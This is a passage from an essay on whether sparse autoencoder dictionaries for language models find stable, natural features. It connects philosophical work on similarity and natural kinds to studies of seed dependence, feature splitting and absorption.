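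Most biologists eventually gave up on overall similarity and classified organisms by common descent. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than a bird, but it shares a more recent ancestor with birds, so classification by descent groups it with birds. Biologists still use similarities, but as evidence of how lineages branched, and the branching happened in one way whatever anyone measures. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, points out that one can still ask whether a natural classification should capture evolutionary history or form and function. An ecologist may have good reasons to group whales with large sharks.

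Separately trained neural networks have no common ancestor to play this role, but two models adapted from the same trained model do, so a biologist's approach might work for them.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Sokal and Sneath expected the similarities to become more stable as they added characters. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that adding every possible character would make all things equally similar. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that the ugly duckling is as much like a swan as two swans are like each other. Blumson gives a general proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, but an example with three birds is enough to show how the theorem works.

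Suppose there are two ducklings, A and B, and a cygnet, C, and that A is the eldest and C the youngest. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a bird, and two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same birds. Each predicate is either true or false of each bird, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

| Predicate | A (duckling) | B (duckling) | C (cygnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
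| is a fish | no | no | no |
| is the eldest | yes | no | no |
| is the middle one | no | yes | no |
| is grey | no | no | yes |
| is yellow | yes | yes | no |
| is not the middle one | yes | no | yes |
| is not the eldest | no | yes | yes |
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |

The ducklings share two predicates, "is yellow" and "is a bird". A and the cygnet also share two, "is not the middle one" and "is a bird", and so do B and the cygnet. Every pair shares exactly two because a predicate true of both birds can be either true or false of the third. By the same reasoning, two predicates are true of the first bird in a pair but not the second, and two are true of the second but not the first. If similarity is the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one of the pair, it is 2/6, or one third, for every pair. With n objects, a predicate shared by a pair can be true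 or false of each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

Most people will want to exclude "is not the middle one" because it doesn't seem to be a real way of being alike, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes it without already favoring some predicates. Banning negative predicates is difficult because, as Blumson points out, "foreign" and "local" are each the negation of the other. Excluding predicates that are true of nothing would remove "is a fish" from the table, but each pair would still share two predicates.

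David Armstrong, an influential defender of the view that only some predicates correspond to real properties, counted "red and square" as a real property but not "red or square". Blumson follows an argument by John Bacon to show that this rule excludes far too many properties. Suppose that red and square are both real properties and that something has both. Armstrong then has to accept "red and square". But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which joins two properties by "or", so he has to reject "red". Applied generally, the argument leaves each thing with at most one property and any two different things with nothing in common.

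Blumson's own solution is to keep all the predicates and weight them differently. If "is yellow" and "is grey" have a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0, the ducklings are completely alike and the cygnet has nothing in common with them. If "is the middle one" and "is not the middle one" have the weight instead, A and the cygnet are completely alike and B has nothing in common with them. Choosing a list of characters also assigns weights, because any character left off the list gets a weight of 0. Sokal and Sneath therefore gave equal weight only to the characters they recorded.

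### Grue emeralds and glasses of water

Nelson Goodman had found a similar problem with predictions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits both the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue, but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

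The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a language starts with. Suppose a language starts with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means the same as "grue" with the colours exchanged. Its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so our word would seem to them to be the artificial one. Goodman favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both grue emeralds and the ugly duckling.

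Goodman extended his criticism to similarity in general in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He was sure that the future would resemble the past, but not sure in what way. For example, given some points on a graph, one can draw a curve that passes through all of them and almost any predicted next point.

Goodman considered weighting properties by their importance, as Blumson later proposed, but thought that importance varied too much with the circumstances to support any firm distinctions. Suppose one glass contains water, a second contains hydrochloric acid, and a third contains water coloured red with vegetable dye. The first two look alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person has an excellent reason to group the first with the third. Goodman added that once someone has specified that those two glasses both contain water, calling them similar adds nothing.

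Another of his examples shows that comparing things two at a time can produce a category whose members have no single property in common. One disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two of the discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three.

Matching latents by cosine similarity can cause a problem related to the one Goodman described. Suppose three dictionaries trained on the same network each contain a latent, and the directions of these latents lie in one plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The middle latent has a similarity of about 0.71 with each of the others, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, but the outer two have a similarity of 0. Someone who merged the dictionaries one match at a time could give all three latents the same name.

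### Where the weights might come from

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the puzzle about grue with what he called our "innate flair" for natural kinds, an inborn sense of which things are alike. Green emeralds strike people as alike in a way that grue ones don't. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggested that natural selection had produced this sense, to the extent that it leads to successful predictions. An animal that couldn't tell which berries were like the ones that had made it ill would be less likely to survive. Quine thought that people revise their standards of similarity as they grow up, and that scientists eventually replace them with standards drawn from theories.

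This explains how people could have a reasonably good weighting without choosing it, but only for the sorts of things that mattered to their ancestors. There is no reason to expect people to have an inborn sense of which activations are alike. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file apparently written by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, divides philosophical problems into those AI researchers must solve and those they must evade, and puts this one in the second group. Researchers who build a system can often evade it, since they only need categories that work. Evading it is harder for someone who wants to know which categories a network already has.

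David Lewis thought that the weighting was part of the world. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that if every class of things corresponds to a property, then any two things share infinitely many properties, however unlike they are. Such properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well", in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*. He held that a small minority of properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that others are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these. Green would then be more natural than grue, whatever words people used.

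If Lewis is right, there is a best classification, but he gives little help with finding it. Blumson objects that everyday things don't usually resemble one another in their fundamental physical properties, and the same may be true of two texts about tennis. Philosophers also disagree about whether they need Lewis's natural properties. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham revise his theories of counterfactuals and other subjects to work without natural properties.

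Richard Boyd proposed a more easily investigated account, in which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal process keeps them together. Members of a bird species share a shape, a song and a diet because they interbreed, descend from common ancestors and live in similar conditions. No single property is essential, so an albino blackbird is still a blackbird. Boyd's account adds a causal explanation to Locke's observation that certain qualities go together, and it shows why kinds are useful for prediction. If one process produces both the song and the diet, someone who hears the song can guess the diet.

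Boyd's idea also suggests a test for latents, although he didn't propose one. A latent would be a good candidate for a kind if a single mechanism in the network explained both which texts activate the latent and how the latent affects the output. A high detection score alone would not be enough. The test would still require judgement, because a researcher might count the processing of "tennis" and "football" as two mechanisms or as parts of a single mechanism for sport.

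John Dupré's promiscuous realism holds that there need not be one correct classification. A botanist counts a tomato as a fruit and a cook counts it as a vegetable. Their purposes differ, but either can be mistaken, because the facts about tomatoes determine whether they belong in the category. On this view, several cross-cutting classifications can all be real. The danger is that almost any grouping might suit somebody's purpose. Magnus discusses promiscuous realism in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* called "The menace of triviality". Dupré's view is most convincing when a category supports predictions that go beyond its definition. Knowing that something is a vegetable helps a cook predict its flavour and how it will cook, while knowing that it is one of the "things that are not the middle one" helps predict very little.

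### The weighting in a sparse dictionary

None of these writers was discussing sparse autoencoders, so applying their arguments to dictionary learning goes beyond what they claimed. The theorem carries over fairly directly if each latent is a predicate that is true of the texts that activate it. Ten texts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of activation, and any two texts are both active in exactly 256 of them. If a dictionary had a latent for every pattern, a report on a tennis final would be as similar to a recipe as to a report on another tennis final. A dictionary can make the two tennis reports more similar to each other than to the recipe only because it contains a small selection of the patterns.

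The network's activations determine part of this selection. A latent responds to activations along one direction, and when there are far more texts than dimensions, most possible groupings of the texts don't correspond to any direction. If the network gives tennis reports similar activations, a direction that picks them out will be easy to find. But there are still infinitely many directions, and the choice among them depends on how sparse the code must be, how many latents there are, and what text the researchers use.

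In an invented example, a network gives texts about tennis the activation (1, 0), texts about injuries (0, 1), and texts about tennis injuries (1, 1). The possible latents are tennis (1, 0), injury (0, 1) and tennis injury (0.71, 0.71), with no offset and no negative weights. The best dictionary is the one with the smallest squared error over 100 texts.

| Latents in dictionary | Most active at once (k) | Texts on tennis / injuries / tennis injuries | Best dictionary | Total error |
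|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 / 45 / 5 | tennis, injury | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 | tennis, tennis injury | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 / 30 / 20 | tennis, injury | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 | all three | 0 |

The best dictionary can change even when the network stays the same. With k = 1, the dictionary of tennis and injury has an error of 1 on every text about a tennis injury, because it can describe only half of the subject. With five such texts, the total error is only 5. With 20, the total is 20, and replacing injury with tennis injury is better, because the new dictionary has an error of 0.5 on each of the 30 texts about other injuries, or 15 in total. If two latents can be active at once, the general injury latent becomes the better choice again. If the dictionary can have a third entry, it can include tennis, injury and tennis injury.

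The dictionary depends on the settings, but that doesn't by itself make it arbitrary. Once someone has fixed the settings, which dictionary has the smallest error is a matter of fact, and a researcher can get it wrong. There can also be reasons for choosing particular settings. If superposition is correct, a preference for sparse codes reflects how the network stores information, much as classification by descent reflects the history of organisms. Mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions only one sparse dictionary fits the data, but they assume sparsity, so the proof can't justify the preference for sparse codes.

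A similar reason is harder to find for the number of latents, which often depends on the computing budget. The number may have to depend on what the list is for. A sports doctor would want an entry for tennis injuries, while a newspaper's indexer might do better with separate entries for tennis and injuries. Dupré would say that both lists could be accurate. The choice is arbitrary in Borges's sense only if neither the list's purpose nor any fact about the network determines it.

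A shared vocabulary would therefore have to specify its settings as well as its entries. Otherwise two dictionaries might disagree because one had more latents or used different text, even if the networks represented the same things. Agreement can also mislead, since two groups that make the same choices might get similar dictionaries partly for that reason. Researchers can test whether the network and settings together determine the features by training a second autoencoder on the same network with the same settings and checking whether it produces the same dictionary.

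## How far repeated runs on one model find the same features

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, changing only the random seed. They used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order for both, and gave each autoencoder 32,768 latents. By their standard for a match, the two autoencoders had only 42% of their latents in common.

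### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Shuffling the latents in a dictionary doesn't change the autoencoder's reconstructions, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one dictionary has latents A and B and the other has X and Y. A has a similarity of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing A with X, its closest match, would leave B with Y, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6.

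They ran the algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, because a match had to hold for both. The results gave some support to the threshold of 0.7, since the pairs fell into one group of close matches and another of nearly unrelated latents. According to an earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, 0.7 excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder partners differed. However, the post gave the shared portion as 53% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact figure seems to depend on details of the training or the analysis.

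The overlap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, where two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. On Pythia, overlap fell when the dictionaries were larger or more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents are therefore much more likely to recur than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never recur, however many runs were added.

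Many of the unmatched latents still had good labels. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, whose label had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, and latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average. But a researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would have had no sign that the citation latent was missing.

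### Why ReLU dictionaries agreed more

Earlier studies of GPT-2, an older language model, had found that over 90% of latents recurred across runs. They used smaller dictionaries and a different design, the ReLU autoencoder, which keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero. Its training penalizes the sum of the scores to keep the code sparse. When Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2, the ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than the TopK ones.

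Their explanation is that training can end at many different local optima, meaning dictionaries that no small change would improve, even if a quite different dictionary would do as well or better. TopK may make this worse because its output can jump. Suppose k is 2 and two latents are nearly tied for second place, with scores of 2.01 and 1.99. A tiny change that reverses their order removes one from the code and adds the other at a strength of about 2. A ReLU latent instead fades to zero gradually. Small differences at the start of training could therefore lead two TopK runs to different dictionaries, although Paulo and Belrose didn't test this explanation directly.

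Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, got the opposite ranking on artificial data. They chose 16 directions in an eight-dimensional space and generated 50,000 activations, each a randomly weighted sum of three of them. TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. The TopK autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right k, values that nobody knows for a real network.

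Song's group also cite a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. Suppose two dictionaries of m latents both reconstruct the data perfectly with k latents at a time, and neither can produce the same activation from two different codes. Then they must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if the data include a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² activations, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. For four latents with k = 2, this is 2 × 6² = 72 activations. For 16,384 latents with k = 64, the number has 363 digits. Fewer may be enough, since the artificial experiment worked with 50,000 activations where the formula gives 940,800. But real dictionaries don't reconstruct the data perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are unique.

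On activations from a real language model, Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents from different TopK runs. This average can't be compared directly with the 42%, because the two figures measure different things. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half of the pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold.

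### Estimating how often each latent recurs

With only a few runs, one can't tell a latent that usually recurs from one that recurred by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one run as the reference and estimated a reappearance probability for each latent i in it:

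p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

The score for latent i is Xᵢ/N, where N is the number of other runs, here 95, and Xᵢ is the number of those runs with at least one latent whose decoder direction has a similarity of 0.7 or more to that of latent i. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 runs scores 0.8.

The mean probability was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the test was easier because it ignored the encoder vectors, and the model and dictionary size also differed. The spread of probabilities is more useful than the mean. Gerasimov's group call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

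They also compared designs with similar numbers of active latents. The table below includes JumpReLU, a design in which each latent has its own learned threshold.

| Design | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries matched most closely across runs but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Some of TopK's extra accuracy may therefore come from latents that differ from run to run.

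Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still reduced the explained variance only slightly, and much less than removing the stable ones did. The effect on GPT-2's next-token prediction followed the same pattern when the reconstructions replaced its real activations. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that mattered a great deal in a few unusual documents would barely affect them.

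Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of labels. Unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to a phrase or a group of related words. Among latents with good detection scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the labels, GPT-5 correctly identified whether a latent was stable in 88% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This is fairly good news for a shared vocabulary, because many of the entries that change between runs are ones few readers would miss.

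### Different directions in the same plane

Two dictionaries can have no matching latents and still cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run finds three latents in a plane, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another finds three in the same plane at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other run, so the best similarity is cos 60° = 0.5. This is below the threshold, so all six latents would count as unmatched.

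Yet both dictionaries can reconstruct any activation in the plane exactly, using at most two latents with positive weights. The first reconstructs the activation (1, 0) with its 0-degree latent alone. The second adds its latents at 60 and 300 degrees:

(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

If k is at least 2, reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either dictionary. The runs share the plane. This is a subspace, the set of all points one can reach by combining some directions.

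Gerasimov's group found that the unstable latents from two runs on GPT-2 occupied much the same subspace, even though the individual latents didn't recur. They found the subspace that best summarized one run's unstable latents, then measured how much of the other run's unstable latents lay inside it. The subspace captured nearly as much of the second run's latents as of the first's.

By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents took up about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equal numbers of stable latents. Knowing that a latent lies somewhere in 500 dimensions doesn't narrow down its direction very far. The researchers also say that the pattern doesn't prove that every unstable latent is a different choice of directions within a shared subspace.

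They did show that such subspaces can cause instability. They made artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, including 20 that lay in a single plane. Separate runs found the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions less well. Unlike the example with two sets of three directions, this one had a single correct set, which the autoencoders failed to find.

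### More training data and crowded neighbours

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether dictionaries agree better when they learn from more text. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match. Their tests included Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, selects the largest scores across a batch of tokens instead of for each token separately.

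| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction improved far less over the same range. One ReLU dictionary's score for preserving Gemma's predictions rose from 0.993 after 5 million tokens to 0.995 after 500 million. A researcher who judged dictionaries by reconstruction alone might therefore stop training long before the latents had settled.

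The overlap between separately seeded runs might be lower than the table shows. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random numbers.

More data doesn't seem to eliminate all unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

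In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, without training more autoencoders, which latents would recur. They trained three runs on Pythia 70M for each of several values of k, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 had stopped activating, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

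The best single predictor of whether a latent recurred across runs was crowding, its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. More crowded latents recurred more often. Lim's group had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find isolated latents, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding correctly identified the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent was active. Combining six measurements from a single run raised the accuracy to 87%.

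Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active, to check whether crowded latents match more often only because they have more candidates nearby. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches seem to be the same latents and not just false matches caused by crowding. The higher match rate of crowded latents also fits the example of the plane better than it first appears, because three directions 120 degrees apart are as isolated from one another as three directions in a plane can be.

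Two latents that are active on the same tokens may still affect the network differently. Li (2026) tested this on two image-recognition models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a latent, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used dictionaries with random directions.

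These figures include poor matches, since every latent in the sample got a partner. But they also suggest that a similarity of 0.7 is too low a threshold for editing a model. If two latents are always active together and equally strongly but their directions have a similarity of 0.7, their contributions to the activation differ by 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6 on the same scale, well above Li's limit of 0.25. The simple rule that best predicted a pass in Li's preliminary tests required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96.

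### Proposed remedies

Gerasimov and colleagues propose building a dictionary from latents pooled across several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, and its labels scored slightly better, 0.850 against 0.818. It did slightly worse on two tests of how precisely the model could be edited by removing latents. A modest number of runs was enough, but all of them must be trained. Some of the chosen latents became less stable during the final training, which suggests that less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

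Archetypal dictionaries constrain learning by tying each direction to typical examples from the training data. Their inventors tested them on image models. Gerasimov's group tried them on text and couldn't get competitive reconstructions, and Song and colleagues warn that the constraint may limit what a dictionary can represent. According to Li, Brzozowski and Chung later traced the stability of these dictionaries to how they are initialized and to the measure used to score them.

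Two runs with the same seed, data and settings should give the same dictionary, so their agreement would not be evidence about the network. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a large public collection. They think another group's success in matching Gemma Scope's latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

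Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard quality measure alongside reconstruction. They argue that researchers could then reuse labels from one run in the next, and would have more reason to trust labels for dictionaries trained on private data that outsiders can't inspect. Reporting consistency would show which labels depended on a single run, though it wouldn't make any dictionary more stable. Most of the published consistency figures may be somewhat too high, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov's group and Lim's group all gave every run the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

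### What seed dependence says about the network

Every run used the same network, so differences between the dictionaries can't come from differences in what it represents. The network and the settings together therefore don't determine what a TopK autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the network uses. The results support this for any single dictionary, but they don't rule out the existence of a complete list.

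Latents could be unstable for at least three reasons, which the rate of recurrence alone can't distinguish. The network could have definite features that dictionary training fails to find, as with the 20 directions squeezed into a plane. It could use a subspace in which no particular directions are special, so that several dictionaries would be equally correct. Or some of its features might not be directions, like the circle of weekdays, and Paulo and Belrose suggest that different runs might then approximate them with different sets of directions. In Borges's terms, which none of these researchers use, an unstable entry would be conjectural in the first case and arbitrary in the second.

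Finding the same feature in repeated runs is better evidence about the network than failing to find it again. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something it learned in training, not only on the text or the autoencoder's design.

Some findings may also hold when the dictionary changes. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, and paired latents from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Even so, a measure of the localization of causal effects stayed stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained from new seeds.

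The simplest precaution for a shared vocabulary would be to list, beside each latent's label, the probability that the latent reappears in another run. Where only a subspace recurs, the vocabulary could have one entry for the whole subspace, although nobody has shown that a subspace of several hundred dimensions can have a useful name.

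## Whether there is one set of basic features at every dictionary size

Dictionaries for the same network can also contain different latents because they differ in size. A small dictionary for a language model might have one latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example in which a larger dictionary had three latents instead: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for encoded ASCII, the standard code for plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Someone compiling a shared vocabulary would have to decide whether to list one entry or three.

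The decision would be easier if there were a single set of basic features that every dictionary should recover. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped to find it by training a large enough dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wanted to detect tokens starting with either could use the two latents together.

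They also found a more serious problem, which they named feature absorption. Another dictionary for the same model had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. But it did not activate on the token "short", which the model could spell correctly. A separate latent for the word "short" activated instead.

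The "short" latent had taken over part of the main latent's function. Chanin's team had located the "starts with S" direction independently by training a simple classifier on the model's activations. The "short" latent pointed along this direction about a fifth as much as the main latent did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first subtracted the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction.

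Training favors this arrangement because it makes the code sparser. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for "short" is (0, 1), so the token "short" has the activation (1, 1). Two latents with these directions can reproduce it at a strength of 1 each. If the second latent's direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that latent can reproduce the activation by itself, at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second dictionary uses one latent instead of two and a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2.

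Chanin and colleagues showed in a simulation that a hierarchy of features is enough to cause absorption. They made activations from four artificial features at right angles to one another and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the latent for the broader feature did not activate when the narrower feature was present. The autoencoder had one latent for each feature, so a shortage of latents did not cause the absorption.

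They then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. A vocabulary entry could therefore have a sensible label and still miss some of the cases that the label covers. For example, a monitor based on a "deception" latent might miss one kind of deception because that kind had its own latent.

### Taking latents apart

Leask's group tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents from one to another. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by group members Bussmann and Leask, gives detailed figures for two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They added each latent of the larger dictionary to the smaller one and checked whether the smaller dictionary's reconstructions improved.

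Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.7. When added to that dictionary, 628 of these reduced the error, which suggests that it had lacked their information. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart, for words like "suggest" and "note", had a similarity of only 0.35. Most of the other 879 latents increased the error when added, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. The threshold only roughly separates latents that add information from those that duplicate it, since 281 of the 879 reduced the error.

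Some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, so they might have been compounds. Leask and colleagues use an example of three colours and three shapes to explain how compounds could arise. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to describe a blue square, but a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" if there is room for all nine.

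Researchers looked for compound latents by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four others from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked out the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The 2,304 directions also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about that size.

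These results are weaker evidence against atomic features than they might seem. The four wrong candidates were random latents, so knowing that one part meant "science" would often have been enough to pick the right one. The sums also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The Einstein latent may well have contained something specific to Einstein, since little in the list except the capital E distinguishes him from Max Planck.

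Writing one direction as a sum of others also doesn't show that the parts are more basic than the whole. In a comment under the earlier post, the researchers report that a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary split into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent dictionary. The weekday direction was close to the average of the directions for single days. One can therefore write Monday as "weekday" plus something else, or write "weekday" as an average of the seven days. Calling either one atomic requires a further principle, such as a preference for descriptions with fewer terms.

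Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They studied only two language models and didn't test the largest dictionaries.

### Concepts that take up several dimensions

The circle of weekdays raises another problem for the idea of one set of basic features. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask's group, found a group of GPT-2 latents that together traced this circle. If the circle lies in a plane, seven latents could describe it, one for each day, but so could three evenly spaced latents rotated to any angle in the plane. The natural unit would then be the circle rather than any particular set of directions.

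According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument by holding that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid dictionaries, so researchers should expect runs with different seeds to disagree. If so, splitting doesn't always bring a dictionary closer to the smallest parts. Going from three latents to seven may just cover the same circle more finely.

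### The argument for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that all this variation is compatible with one basic set of features. Their theory has a single postulate, a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. It requires every activation f(x) to equal A·z(x) exactly, where A holds the M directions and z(x) their weights, at most K of them above zero and none below. The directions also have to be independent enough that, for some constant γ above zero,

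‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of weights v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The reason for 2K is that two descriptions with K entries each can differ in up to 2K places. The condition ensures that two different descriptions never give the same activation.

Their first theorem compares this dictionary with any other well-behaved dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly, has m directions and uses at most k at once. If the texts are rich enough, k can't be less than K. If m is less than M, k must be at least 2K, so a smaller vocabulary would need descriptions at least twice as long for some texts. If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their entries. Peng and colleagues therefore call the features in z atomic. They used AI to prove the general versions of their theorems and checked the proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

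"Rich enough" means that, for every choice of K features, the texts combine them in such varied strengths that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the results. In the example of coloured shapes, the nine-latent dictionary describes every shape with one latent, although the six basic features need two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shapes aren't rich enough when every blue square is equally blue and equally square. If blueness and squareness varied independently, one "blue square" latent couldn't reproduce all the combinations.

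The theorem concerns perfect dictionaries, whereas real ones are approximate and probably too small. Peng's second theorem, the recovery principle, deals with these. Let pᵢ be the proportion of texts in which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these proportions for all features after the m most common. A dictionary with m latents, the right sparsity and close to the smallest possible error must contain a close match for feature i if

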